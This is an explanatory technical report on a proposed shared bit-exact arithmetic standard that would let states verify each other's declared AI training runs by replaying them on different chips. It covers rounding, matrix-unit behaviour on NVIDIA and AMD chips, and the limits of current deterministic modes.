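# A shared bit-exact arithmetic standard for verifying AI training across different chips

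## Why the same training run gives different bits on different chips

A shared arithmetic standard for AI training, also called a canonical arithmetic, is a proposed set of rules that would fix the number formats, rounding and operations so exactly that every conforming chip, whoever made it, returns the same bits. It would be used for verification. Governments that agree to limit or report the training of powerful AI models will want to check one another's declarations, and one way to do so is to redo part of the declared calculation and compare the answers.

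Under such an agreement, one state, the prover, declares a training run and hands over its records: the program, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The other state, the verifier, checks the run by replay. It picks a stretch between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, runs the same program over the same data on its own chips, and compares its result with the later checkpoint. If the two states' chips are of different makes, the results will usually differ even when the prover declared everything truthfully and the verifier made no mistake. The differences first appear only in the last digits of some numbers, and they grow with the length of the stretch. The verifier therefore cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the prover lied.

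Rival states may well have different chips, because export controls can keep one side from buying what the other uses. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites the American controls of October 2022, which denied high-performance chips to China.

### One training step

A neural network is a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps. A step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the formula and measure how wrong its predictions are. They then work backward through the formula to find the gradient, which tells for each weight how the error would change if that weight changed a little. In a large run many groups of chips do this at once, each on its own share of the batch, so each group ends up with a partial gradient. In the all-reduce the groups add up these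 partial gradients and share the total. Last comes the weight update, which in its simplest form is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the total gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The next step starts from the new weights.

Most of the arithmetic in a step is general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, a chip computes every entry of the result as a sum of products:

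c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_in·b_nj

These sums are long. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B represents each piece of text between layers as a list of 16,384 numbers, a figure that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses in a worked example. Multiplying such a list by a matrix of weights means adding 16,384 products for each entry of the result.

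The all-reduce is also a sum, computed across the whole cluster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that in training this model, each group of 128 chips would send about 812 gigabytes of gradients and receive as much in each 6.2-second step. A central server can collect all the gradients and average them, or the chips can pass partial sums around a ring. In exact arithmetic both methods give the same total, but they add the gradients in different orders.

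### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds whatever does not fit. The usual format is floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, a string of significant digits, and an exponent that places the binary point. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so it holds every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216. From there to 2^25 it holds only the even numbers, from 2^25 to 2^26 only the multiples of four, and so on. When an exact result falls into one of these gaps, the chip returns the nearest number the format can hold. If the result is halfway between two such numbers, the usual rule picks the one whose last binary digit is zero.

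Now add 1 to 2^24. The exact answer, 16,777,217, lies halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the rule for ties picks 16,777,216. The 1 has vanished. Add another 1 and it vanishes too. But a chip that adds the two ones to each other first gets 2, and 2^24 + 2 fits the format exactly:

(2^24 + 1) + 1 = 2^24

2^24 + (1 + 1) = 2^24 + 2

Floating-point addition, unlike addition of real numbers, is not associative, which means the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. If one chip starts from 2^24 in 32-bit floating point and adds 1 a million times, one at a time, the total stays at 2^24 because each sum is rounded back down. If another chip adds up the million ones first and then adds 2^24, it gets the correct total, 17,777,216. The results differ by a million even though both chips followed the rounding rule at every addition, so neither chip is defective and neither operator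 has cheated.

This happens sooner in shorter formats. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, has only 8 significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 gives 256. Chips therefore tend to keep the running total of a sum in a longer format, in a register called the accumulator. The accumulator's exact behavior is one way chips differ.

There are fifteen ways to add four numbers two at a time, and an astronomical number of ways to add 16,384 products. Chip designers choose among them for speed. Adding the products one after another would leave most of a chip's thousands of arithmetic units idle, so the chip splits the sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and combines the partial totals. The split depends on the chip's matrix unit (the circuit that multiplies small blocks of matrices), the software library, the shape of the matrices and how many chips share the work. *Verifying International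 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names both algorithmic choices and device differences as causes of a varying order, and adds that using a different precision for intermediate results can change the rounding independently of the order.

### How a small difference grows

A discrepancy in the seventh or eighth decimal digit would be easy to live with if it stayed there. But each training step takes the output of the previous step as its input. Write δ(t) for the difference between the weights of the two runs after step t. Each run computes its next gradient from its own weights, so as long as the difference is small, and for the simple update rule above,

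δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) · δ(t) + r(t)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights change, I is the identity matrix, and r(t) is the new rounding difference from this step. In some directions, the factor I − ηH shrinks the old difference toward zero. In others, for instance where the error surface curves downward, the factor enlarges the old difference at each step, while r(t) keeps adding new differences that grow in the same way. At an illustrative growth rate of 1 percent per step, a difference of one part in ten million would become as large as the weights after about 1,600 steps. Real rates vary over a run, and the approximation breaks down before the difference gets that large.

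Some operations immediately turn a tiny difference into a large one. A mixture-of-experts model scores its many sub-networks and uses the scores to choose a few to process each piece of text. When two scores nearly tie, a difference in the last bit can change which sub-network is chosen, and the two runs then perform different computations. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule for updating weights), divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. Its first step therefore moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. If a rounding difference flips the sign of a gradient close to zero, the corresponding weight moves the opposite way.

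### Repeatable on one machine, or the same on every machine

Shavit attributes the problem to "hardware-level noise" and expects even two runs of the same sequence of updates to diverge gradually. The term "noise" conflates two problems that need different solutions.

A program has run-to-run determinism if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software. It can lose this property when several arithmetic units add into one shared total in whatever order they finish. Programmers use these additions, called atomics, for speed. Baker and colleagues quote an engineer, then at Google, who said that GPUs perform better with them. Avoiding atomics and fixing the random seeds removes much of this variation. Cross-hardware reproducibility is a stronger property because it requires the same bits on different chips, including chips from different makers. A program can be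 repeatable on each of two chips and still give different bits on one than on the other.

In practice, getting the same bits each time from a fixed setup is easier than the talk of noise suggests. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* reports tests of inference, which is the use of a finished model, in dozens of setups. In nearly all of them, the results repeated bit for bit as long as the settings stayed fixed, and the differences between setups were consistent rather than random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a similar result for two common inference programs, whose outputs it describes as "deterministic but non-invariant", meaning that they are the same each time under the same conditions but differ when the conditions change. These results carry over only partly to training, because training adds the backward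 pass and the all-reduce, which have many more places where the order of operations may be uncontrolled.

Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on Google's own TPU chips, using infrastructure that the developers, quoted by Baker and colleagues, call fully deterministic. This is run-to-run determinism at the scale of a frontier model, but it would not help a verifier whose data center holds only NVIDIA or Huawei chips. Those chips would have to reproduce every grouping and every rounding of the TPU.

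The differences between chips come from the order in which each chip adds numbers and how it handles each rounding. Because these differences are consistent rather than random, a standard can in principle remove them by specifying both the order and the rounding.

### Replay in proposals for AI agreements

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which developers show that they own a model by producing a training record that someone else can partly re-run. Shavit later adapted the idea for use by states. In Shavit's design, firmware on each AI chip occasionally records a hash (a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit changes) of the weights in the chip's memory, and the party being inspected keeps a full transcript of the run. Inspectors later choose segments of the transcript and recompute them.

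Shavit's remedy for the mismatch is a tolerance. The verifier accepts a recomputed checkpoint W′ if its distance from the declared checkpoint W is small enough:

‖W − W′‖₂ < ε

with ε depending on the reproduction noise and on the number of steps in the segment. The hash only pins down which weights the prover recorded; the comparison with the recomputed weights remains approximate. In an appendix Shavit asks the prover to make its training repeatable, up to low-level noise, on similar but not identical hardware, and calls this a nontrivial challenge in itself. The appendix also contains a way around differing hardware: one "trusted cluster" for each type of training chip. A trusted cluster is a set of chips, cut off from the outside world, that both sides have agreed to trust.

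Baker and colleagues give the fullest treatment of the problem. They warn that a verifier may fail to replicate an honest prover's program, since much large-scale training and inference depends on both the specific hardware products and the hardware's random behavior. They write that each source of variation could be controlled, "potentially at significant cost", or modeled statistically so that the verifier can tell ordinary variation from signs of cheating. They find some experiments by Choi and colleagues, who proposed a protocol in 2023 for proving which data went into a model, somewhat reassuring. On their reading, the hardware's random behavior in those experiments made only small differences compared with the signs of non-compliance. Baker and colleagues do not extend this reassurance from repeated runs to a change of chip.

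For inference they go further and argue that exact replication is feasible. They list six obstacles, each with a cure:

| Obstacle to exact replay of inference | Cure in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The program draws random numbers on purpose | Record the random seeds and share them |
| A mixture-of-experts model routes one input according to the others in its batch | Replay whole batches |
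| Rounding depends on the order of additions or on intermediate precision | Compute in integers of a consistent precision, or use fully deterministic infrastructure |
| Totals that overflow their format get different treatment, or treatment that depends on order | Let the totals wrap around, like a car's odometer |
| The two sides round differently, for instance after a division | Use the same rounding procedure |
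| Hardware faults | Repeat computations that show large discrepancies, and monitor and correct errors |

They offer no such list for training, and the fix for rounding is not easy to apply there. Converting a finished model's weights to integers is common practice, but training entirely in integers is a separate research problem.

Scher and Thiergart want the replay to run in a data center that all parties trust not to leak secrets, and estimate that the mechanism needs one to five years of development. The prover would keep a registry with checkpoints, data, hyperparameters, the random seed and everything else that replication requires. If replication has to be exact, the registry must include many more details, such as the order of every sum. They ask that the re-run workload "matches" the declared one, but do not define a match in their description of the mechanism. Elsewhere they suggest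 confirming that a deployed model is the trained one by re-running parts of the training and comparing a hash of the final weights with the weights in use. If that hash comes from recomputed weights, any difference in rounding will make an honest developer fail the check.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a "mutually verified data center" for privacy-preserving computations. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) summarizes another part of their scheme as "digital perimeters", which commit a cluster to a record of its network traffic. This commitment stops a prover from changing its inputs and outputs afterward, but it does not make another chip reproduce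 the outputs. If the mutually verified data center replays the prover's computations, its results may also differ unless its chips' arithmetic matches the prover's.

### The proposal and where it stands

Before the run begins, the agreement or a technical annex to it would define a canonical arithmetic, which specifies the exact result of every operation in a declared training run, down to the last bit. The prover would train under those rules on its own chips and, at agreed steps, publish a state hash, a fingerprint of the weights and the optimizer's stored values. The verifier would replay a segment of the run on any conforming chips it trusts and compare hashes. It would not need a cluster of the same chips the prover used, or a tolerance within which a dishonest prover might hide something.

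A shared standard can prescribe the order of every addition, require sums so exact that the order no longer matters, or move training into integers, where addition is exact unless a total overflows. With any of these approaches, every part of the training system has to conform, including the software library, the all-reduce and data loading, because a single rounding difference anywhere changes the hash.

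Engineers have built and tested the technical parts, but no known treaty or draft treaty adopts a canonical arithmetic. Verification plans for rival states are also at an early stage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya presents a plan for an "arms-control-like" agreement as a working draft and asks specialists to point out errors. The closest the policy literature comes to a canonical arithmetic is Baker and colleagues' advice to use consistent integer precision, shared rounding and wrapping overflow for inference.

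An alternative approach needs no common standard. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* leaves the prover's arithmetic unchanged and has the verifier reproduce it by simulating the GPU's rounding in software. So far this is a method for inference. The verifier does the extra work afterward, separately for each kind of chip. Under a common standard, the prover would instead have to adopt the prescribed arithmetic before training starts and bear its computational overhead in every step of the run.

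## Where two accelerators disagree in their arithmetic

Anyone drafting a canonical arithmetic needs to know where two chips can return different bits, and whether each difference can be removed in software or is built into the circuits. Researchers have identified most of these differences for NVIDIA and AMD chips, largely by experiment, because the manufacturers do not publish them.

In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 8-billion-parameter language model on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210, two data-center chips of comparable age. Only 9.26 percent of the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next piece of text, matched bit for bit.

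To find where the mismatch began, they ran one of the model's matrix multiplications on both chips in three ways. With each vendor's own library, 14,738 of the 15,552 results differed. They then wrote a kernel (a program that performs one operation on an accelerator) that processed the matrix blocks in the same order on both chips, and 15,211 results differed. Finally, they bypassed the matrix units and had the chips' ordinary arithmetic units add the products one at a time, in order, and all 15,552 results agreed.

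In this experiment, much of the disagreement arises inside the matrix units, whose arithmetic no library setting can change. Avoiding those units altogether would be slow, because they run some calculations at least ten times as fast as the ordinary units, according to *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026).

The mismatch also affects training. Fuadi and colleagues trained two small "student" models to imitate the same larger model, which ran on AMD hardware for one student and on NVIDIA hardware for the other. Although they fixed every random seed, the two students gave different answers to 431 questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

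### Inside the matrix unit

Researchers feed a matrix unit chosen numbers to learn how it adds. One test puts a huge number X in one position of a sum, −X in another, and the same tiny number y everywhere else. The sum loses any y that the unit adds before X and −X cancel, so dividing the output by y gives the number of terms added afterward. Repeating the test with X and −X in different positions reveals the whole order of addition.

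In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this and similar tests to build models of eight NVIDIA and two AMD chip generations. The models matched the hardware bit for bit on more than a million random inputs per instruction, except for the exact codes that some instructions return for invalid results.

The A100 is a good chip to start with. Its usual instruction for 16-bit inputs adds sixteen products to a running total, in two blocks of eight. For each block, the unit multiplies the numbers exactly and finds the largest exponent E among the eight products and the running total c. It lines up every term with that exponent, cuts off the digits that fall outside a fixed window, and adds what remains:

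block sum = 2^E · [cut(c / 2^E) + cut(p_1 / 2^E) + … + cut(p_8 / 2^E)]

Here p_1 to p_8 are the products, and "cut" drops everything after the 24th binary place. The product of two significands can be almost 4, so the window also has two bits before the binary point, making it 26 bits wide. The remaining terms are whole multiples of one small unit, so the chip can add them as integers without further error. It then converts the sum to 32-bit floating point, again by dropping extra digits, and the second block starts from that result.

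Within a block, the order of the products doesn't affect the sum, because integer addition is exact. Moving a product from the first block to the second can change the result, because digits are cut off at a different place and the running total has already lost some of its digits.

The unit computes a product's exponent by adding the exponents of the two factors, and it does not normalize the result. It therefore treats 1.5 × 1.5 as 2.25 with exponent 0, but 1 × 2.25 as 1.125 with exponent 1. In the second case, the window sits one place higher and cuts off more of the other terms. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) demonstrates this by adding 2^−23 and two copies of 2^−24 to each product. The A100 returns 2.25 + 2^−22 for 1.5 × 1.5 and 2.25 for 1 × 2.25. An earlier model of the A100 that lacked this detail gave wrong bits for 15.5 percent of random 16-bit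 inputs.

Later NVIDIA chips use the same method with a wider window and larger blocks. AMD has used a different method in each of the three generations that *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) examines. The table below describes 16-bit floating-point inputs (FP16, which has 11 significant binary digits) with a 32-bit running total.

| Chip | Products per block | How the unit adds them | When the running total joins | Final rounding |
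|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | Cuts after 23 places, adds as integers | With the products | Drops surplus digits |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | Cuts after 24 places, adds as integers | With the products | Drops surplus digits |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | Cuts after 25 places, adds as integers | With the products | Drops surplus digits |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | Adds exactly | With the products | To nearest |
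| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4 | Adds in pairs, rounding each sum to 32-bit floating point | After the products | To nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | Cuts after 24 places, adds as integers | After the products, with downward rounding | To nearest |

The A100 and H100 return different results for 1 × 1 plus four products that each equal 2^−25. The exact answer is 1 + 2^−23, which fits in a 32-bit floating-point number. The H100 keeps 25 binary places and returns the exact answer. The A100 keeps only 24, so it drops each of the four small products before adding and returns 1.

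Between vendors the gap can be much wider. Xie and colleagues give this case, in which the last term is the running total:

2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001

Since 2048 is 2^11, each product has exponent 22. With 24 places after the point, the smallest amount that fits in the window is 2^(22−24), or 0.25.

- The A100 lines up all three terms together. The running total is far smaller than 0.25, so the unit cuts it to zero, and the answer is 0.
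- The MI300X adds the two products first and gets zero, but leaves the window where it was. It then fits the running total into the window by rounding down, toward minus infinity. The next multiple of 0.25 below −0.000001 is −0.25, and that is the answer.
- The MI250X adds the products with ordinary 32-bit additions, so they cancel completely before the running total joins. By the rules that Xie and colleagues give for this chip, the answer is −0.000001, which is correct.

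The downward rounding also affects random inputs, not just contrived ones like these. When Xie and colleagues simulated the MI300X on large random matrices with small running totals, its errors were biased toward negative values. A hypothetical version that truncated toward zero showed no such bias. AMD seems to have noticed the problem, because the same chip's instructions for 8-bit inputs set a running total to zero when it is that far below the products.

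Chips also differ in their arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point (FP8) numbers. The H100's native FP8 instruction keeps only 13 places after the point, while NVIDIA's next data-center chip, the B200, keeps 25. Xie and colleagues connect the H100's low precision to a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that it degraded the training of its model. The H100 also has a second FP8 instruction, which according to Khattak and Mikaitis converts the inputs to 16 bits and processes them in the 16-bit circuits. The same FP8 multiplication can therefore produce two different results on one chip, depending on which instruction the programmer chooses.

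The same input bits can represent different numbers on different chips. The MI300X uses a variant of FP8 whose exponents are one lower than in the version on NVIDIA chips, so a given eight-bit pattern usually represents half the value it would on an NVIDIA chip.

A standard that required chips to "do what NVIDIA's chips do" would thus have to name a chip, a number format and an instruction, and describe the arithmetic very carefully. The article by Xie and colleagues gives 31 binary places for one intermediate step in the MI300X, where Khattak and colleagues measured 32. The program published with the article already had the right value. An error of one binary place in the text of a standard would be enough to make honest replays fail, so drafters have a reason to publish a reference program too.

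Khattak and colleagues conclude that software control cannot make different makers' matrix units agree, and this holds for ordinary floating-point inputs. Software can still bypass the units, as Fuadi and colleagues did, or give them numbers so coarse that no digit falls outside the window and the units' different rules for cutting digits never apply.

### Sums that software arranges

A matrix instruction adds between four and a few dozen products for each result. To sum 16,384 products, software has to chain many instructions together, and it can do so in many ways. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked out which of these choices change the bits of the sum.

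Libraries divide the result matrix into rectangular tiles and give each tile to one group of threads. In the plain method, that group computes each sum from start to end. In split-K, several groups share each sum, for example four groups adding 4,096 products each, and then combine their partial totals. This keeps more of the chip busy when the result matrix is small, but it changes how the additions are grouped. If the library also stores the partial totals in a shorter format before combining them, it adds a rounding that the plain method does not have.

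GPUs compute sums outside the matrix unit, such as the one needed to average a layer's outputs, in three steps. Each thread adds the values in its own registers, then the threads in a bundle combine their totals, and then the bundles combine theirs through shared memory. A bundle has 32 threads on NVIDIA chips and 64 on AMD's data-center chips, so a kernel in which each bundle adds up its own share will group the numbers differently on the two unless the programmer prevents it.

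Other settings affect only speed. Yang and colleagues found that a kernel can load data further ahead, or assign some threads only to load data, without changing any bit of the result, because the order of additions stays the same. A standard can leave such settings to each operator.

Programmers often do not make these choices. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library selects a kernel based on the shapes of the matrices, using rules that NVIDIA keeps secret. Other systems use an autotuner, which times many versions of a kernel on the machine where it will run and keeps the fastest. Two verifiers with identical chips could end up with different versions, and the timings do not show which versions produce results that match bit for bit.

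*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports tests of finished models on NVIDIA chips. Changing how many requests the chip processed together generally changed the results for the first request, because the matrices had a different shape and the library switched kernels. This effect disappeared while the model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). Major updates of the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. Minor firmware differences did not change the results, and neither did spreading the model's layers over one, two or four chips, since that only passes finished numbers between chips.

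Software can control all of these choices. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the order of additions in cuBLAS from the outside and wrote kernels that matched it bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA chips, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. But the second of Fuadi and colleagues' three trials showed that using the same order is not enough to make results match across vendors.

#### Atomic additions

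The choices above preserve run-to-run determinism, but atomic additions do not. The hardware lets each thread finish adding to a shared total before another can change it, so no contribution is lost. But the order in which threads arrive can differ between runs, because it depends on factors such as which thread was waiting for memory.

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of leaving the order of addition uncontrolled. Ten runs of one parallel sum on an ordinary processor gave five totals, which differed from about the sixteenth significant digit on. With the order fixed, all ten runs gave the same total.

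They also tested whether the variation on graphics chips follows a normal distribution, by adding up each of 100 lists of a million numbers 10,000 times. The errors were normally distributed when groups of threads first added their own shares in a fixed order and then added only the group totals atomically, but not when NVIDIA chips added every number atomically. A verifier who assumes normally distributed errors when setting a tolerance for replay may therefore set it wrongly.

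Atomic additions are simple to replace in principle. Shanmugavelu and colleagues describe one method in which each group of threads writes its total to its own place in memory, then adds one to a shared counter. The last group to finish adds up the stored totals in a fixed order. The counter still uses atomic additions, but it holds whole numbers, so the order of the updates does not change its final value.

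Inference software now rarely uses atomic additions. In the tests of finished models, they were the only source of real run-to-run variation, which came from particular kernels for compressed models. The same compressed model gave identical results on every run with one kernel, but its results varied between runs with another. Training has more places where atomic additions can occur, because many threads contribute to the same gradient in the backward pass.

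#### The all-reduce

A separate communication library, NCCL on NVIDIA chips and RCCL on AMD's, carries out the all-reduce. The order of addition depends on the number of chips and how the library connects them, and it can vary even within one gradient. In a ring, the library cuts the gradient into slices and starts summing each slice at a different chip.

Unless the standard makes sums independent of order, the declaration of any training run should specify the parallelism layout, meaning how the work is divided among and within chips. Software controls the layout and the order of addition, but some of NVIDIA's network switches can do the additions themselves. An operator would have to turn that feature off or include the switch in the standard.

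### Single operations

Two chips can also return different results for a single operation on the same input. The IEEE 754 standard, which governs ordinary floating-point arithmetic, fixes the result of addition, multiplication, division and square root to the last bit, but not of exponentials or trigonometric functions. Training uses these functions constantly. The attention layers of a language model use exponentials to turn scores into weights, and many models encode the position of each word with sines and cosines.

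NVIDIA chips have special circuits that look up approximate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots in built-in tables. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that these circuits always give the same result for the same input, but that the result can be up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded answer. The tables differ between chip designs. Trigonometric functions usually come from a software library, and different libraries, or different versions of one library, give different results for a fraction of inputs. A standard can avoid both problems by defining each function as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, which every chip can carry out in its ordinary arithmetic units.

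Such a sequence must also specify where to use fused multiply-add, which computes a·b + c with one rounding. Separate instructions round twice, once after the multiplication and once after the addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, let a and b both be 1 + 2^−12 and let c be −(1 + 2^−11). The exact product is 1 + 2^−11 + 2^−24. Rounding the product drops the last term, so the separate instructions return 0, while the fused one returns 2^−24. Compilers often choose whether to fuse, but programmers can forbid or require it.

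#### Very small numbers

Floating-point numbers below a certain size, called subnormal numbers, lose significant digits as they get smaller. Some chips replace them with zero. The MI210 and MI250 do this in their matrix units for 16-bit inputs, so multiplying 2^−24, the smallest positive FP16 number, by 1 gives 0. The AMD generations before and after these chips keep subnormal numbers, as do NVIDIA's chips.

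This matters in training because gradients are often tiny. Xie and colleagues cite a warning from the developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, that FP16 training on these chips may fail to converge. The workaround is to convert the numbers for the backward pass to bfloat16, which has a far wider range but fewer digits. Software cannot switch the behavior off inside the matrix instruction, but it can scale the inputs so that subnormal numbers do not occur.

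The MI300X turns any product of 2^128 or more into infinity, even if the next term would have cancelled it. NVIDIA's units keep such products finite until the sum is complete.

#### Random numbers

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and sometimes switch off parts of the network. To reproduce them, both sides need the same seed, the same generator and the same rule for assigning its numbers to threads. A rule that depends on the number of threads gives different results on different chips. Generators typically work in integers, so a standard can fix their output exactly. The step that turns uniform random numbers into normally distributed ones often uses logarithms and cosines, so it needs the same treatment as any other approximate function. Published measurements of differences between chips mostly don't cover random numbers, perhaps because the solution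 is straightforward.

#### Compilers and drivers

Even when a programmer specifies the right order of operations, the compiled program may not follow it. Compilers have "fast-math" modes that rearrange formulas as if floating-point addition were associative. According to Yang and colleagues, the vendor's assembler, which produces the final machine code, may also regroup a sum where it treats this as safe. Some programs are delivered in an intermediate form that the graphics driver translates when they start, so a driver update can change the bits even if the program stays the same. Since chips of different makes cannot run the same machine code, a standard would have to define results and leave each operator to show that its own compiler and driver produce them.

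### Ascend, TPU and Trainium

For an agreement between the United States and China, the most important comparison would probably be between NVIDIA's chips and Huawei's Ascend, but the research literature appears to contain no bit-level model of the Ascend matrix unit.

The available facts are basic. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) reports that the unit in the Ascend 910B accepts 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers and 4-bit and 8-bit integers. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) compares results from the older 910A with a 64-bit reference. The comparison gives the size of the errors but not the rule that produced them, and two chips with errors of the same size can still produce results that differ in most of their bits.

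The 910B3 multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32-bit integers, as *AscendFHE* (2026) describes. The missing rounding model would not matter for this kind of calculation, as long as no total overflows.

There also seem to be no bit-level studies of Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. The tests that revealed the NVIDIA and AMD rules require only that the manufacturer provide a way to run single matrix instructions on chosen inputs, so a government that owns Ascend chips could run the tests itself. Drafters would need the results before writing any floating-point rule that relies on all parties' matrix units.

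### The inventory

| Source of disagreement | Layer | Can software remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Window width, block size and rounding in the matrix unit | Chip | No. It can bypass the unit or use only numbers that the unit adds exactly |
| Several matrix instructions for the same inputs | Chip and kernel | Only between chips that share an instruction with the same arithmetic |
| Different FP8 encodings | Chip | Yes, by using a format that both chips read alike, such as bfloat16 |
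| Subnormal numbers set to zero, early overflow to infinity | Chip | Not inside the instruction. Scaling the inputs can avoid both |
| Approximate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots | Chip | Yes, by computing them from basic operations |
| Trigonometric and other library functions | Math library | Yes, by prescribing the formula |
| Tile shape, split-K, threads per sum, format of partial totals | Kernel library | Yes, but closed libraries need replacing or reconstructing |
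| Automatic choice of kernels | Library or autotuner | Yes, by fixing the choice or allowing only versions that agree |
| Atomic additions | Kernel | Yes, by storing partial totals and adding them in order |
| Fused or separate multiply-add | Compiler | Yes, by stating which to use at each step |
| Regrouping of sums | Compiler, assembler, driver | Mostly. Each new version needs checking |
| Random number generators | Training framework | Yes, by prescribing the generator and how threads share it |
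| Order of the all-reduce | Communication library, sometimes network switches | Yes, with any addition inside the switches turned off |

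## What today's deterministic modes guarantee

AI developers can already switch on settings that make a computation repeat bit for bit, and they use them mostly for debugging. In a run that lasts weeks, a software bug or a hardware fault can corrupt the weights long before anyone notices. Exact repetition lets an engineer find the operation where a good run and a bad run first differ. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes this way of debugging production training runs. A prover may therefore want some determinism regardless of what a treaty requires.

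All the available settings provide run-to-run determinism. Some also keep results the same when the batch size or the number of chips changes. None guarantees that a training run will produce the same results on chips from different makers.

### Switches in frameworks and libraries

PyTorch builds a training program out of operators, such as multiplying two matrices or adding rows at given positions, and often has several implementations of the same operator. In deterministic mode, it picks an implementation whose results repeat exactly and stops with an error if it has none. According to Yang and colleagues, this guarantee covers only one release of PyTorch on one platform. A verifier with a newer release or a different chip has no guarantee of matching the original results, even if its own runs repeat exactly.

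The error at least keeps a prover from training for weeks with an operator whose results don't repeat, but it can be unexpected. Shanmugavelu and colleagues got it when they asked for a deterministic version of scatter_reduce, an operator that sums values in groups. They warn that PyTorch's documentation may not be accurate for every system and version.

How much determinism slows training depends heavily on the operator. In their 2024 tests on an NVIDIA H100, the ordinary version of index_add, which adds rows at given positions, took 12.8 microseconds and the deterministic version took 161. Training a small network that relies on this operator took 0.18 seconds with the ordinary version and 0.48 with the deterministic one. With the ordinary version, a thousand training runs produced a thousand different sets of weights, although index_add was the only operator that varied. *Randomness in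 Neural Network Training* (2022), by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that determinism increased training time by as much as 746 percent for image models trained on NVIDIA GPUs with TensorFlow, another framework. Neither result is a good guide to large language models, where most of the computing time goes to multiplying matrices.

Yang and colleagues report that Intel's oneMKL, a mathematics library for ordinary processors, gives repeatable results only if the executable, the number of threads and the code path all stay fixed. A code path is a version of a routine for one set of processor instructions, and the library normally chooses the one that suits the machine. Intel warns that fixing the path can more than halve the library's speed. In AI training, these limits matter only for the work that runs outside the accelerators.

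NVIDIA promises that a given version of cuBLAS, its matrix library, will produce the same bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors. The promise excludes programs that run several streams of work at once, because cuBLAS may then use its scratch memory differently from run to run. A setting that fixes the scratch memory removes this exception. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that audits inference by running it again. The system forbids atomic additions in cuBLAS, and the paper reports that repeated tests have confirmed the library's determinism. EigenAI's own matrix kernels, which add in a fixed binary tree, reach 95 to 98 percent of cuBLAS's speed on NVIDIA's H100 generation of GPUs.

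The guarantee holds only for a given multiplication, since cuBLAS may switch kernels when the matrices change shape. Reproducing a whole model's results requires holding more things fixed than NVIDIA's wording suggests. In the tests reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the GPU model, the versions of all the software, the number format, the kernel variant and the number of GPUs sharing each layer had to stay the same.

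CUB, NVIDIA's library of parallel building blocks, has a sum that gives the same result on every run. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed it on lists of about four million numbers. It was slower than the fastest method, which used atomic additions, by 6.5 percent on an older NVIDIA V100 and 4.5 percent on a GH200. On an AMD MI250X, where they used AMD's version of the library, a deterministic method was the fastest. Newer versions of CUB also have a setting called gpu_to_gpu, which guarantees the same sum on different NVIDIA GPUs. It is the only one of these library guarantees that extends to a different chip model, but it doesn't cover matrix multiplication or other makers' chips.

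Google's TPUs get much of their determinism from the hardware. Zhuang and colleagues describe a single-threaded design without the caches and out-of-order execution that make timing vary on other chips. With JAX, Google's framework for these chips, the XLA compiler still decides how to group the sums. A fixed hardware schedule guarantees that a compiled program produces the same bits on every run, but not that a later version of the compiler, or a GPU, would match them.

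AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's Primus training software, distinguishes seeded reproducibility from bitwise determinism. A run is "reproducible (seeded)" if the same seed, configuration, hardware and software give the same trajectory, which AMD says takes little to achieve. Bitwise determinism has its own mode, which reduces performance. A treaty text could easily confuse the two, because a declaration that a run is "reproducible" could refer to either.

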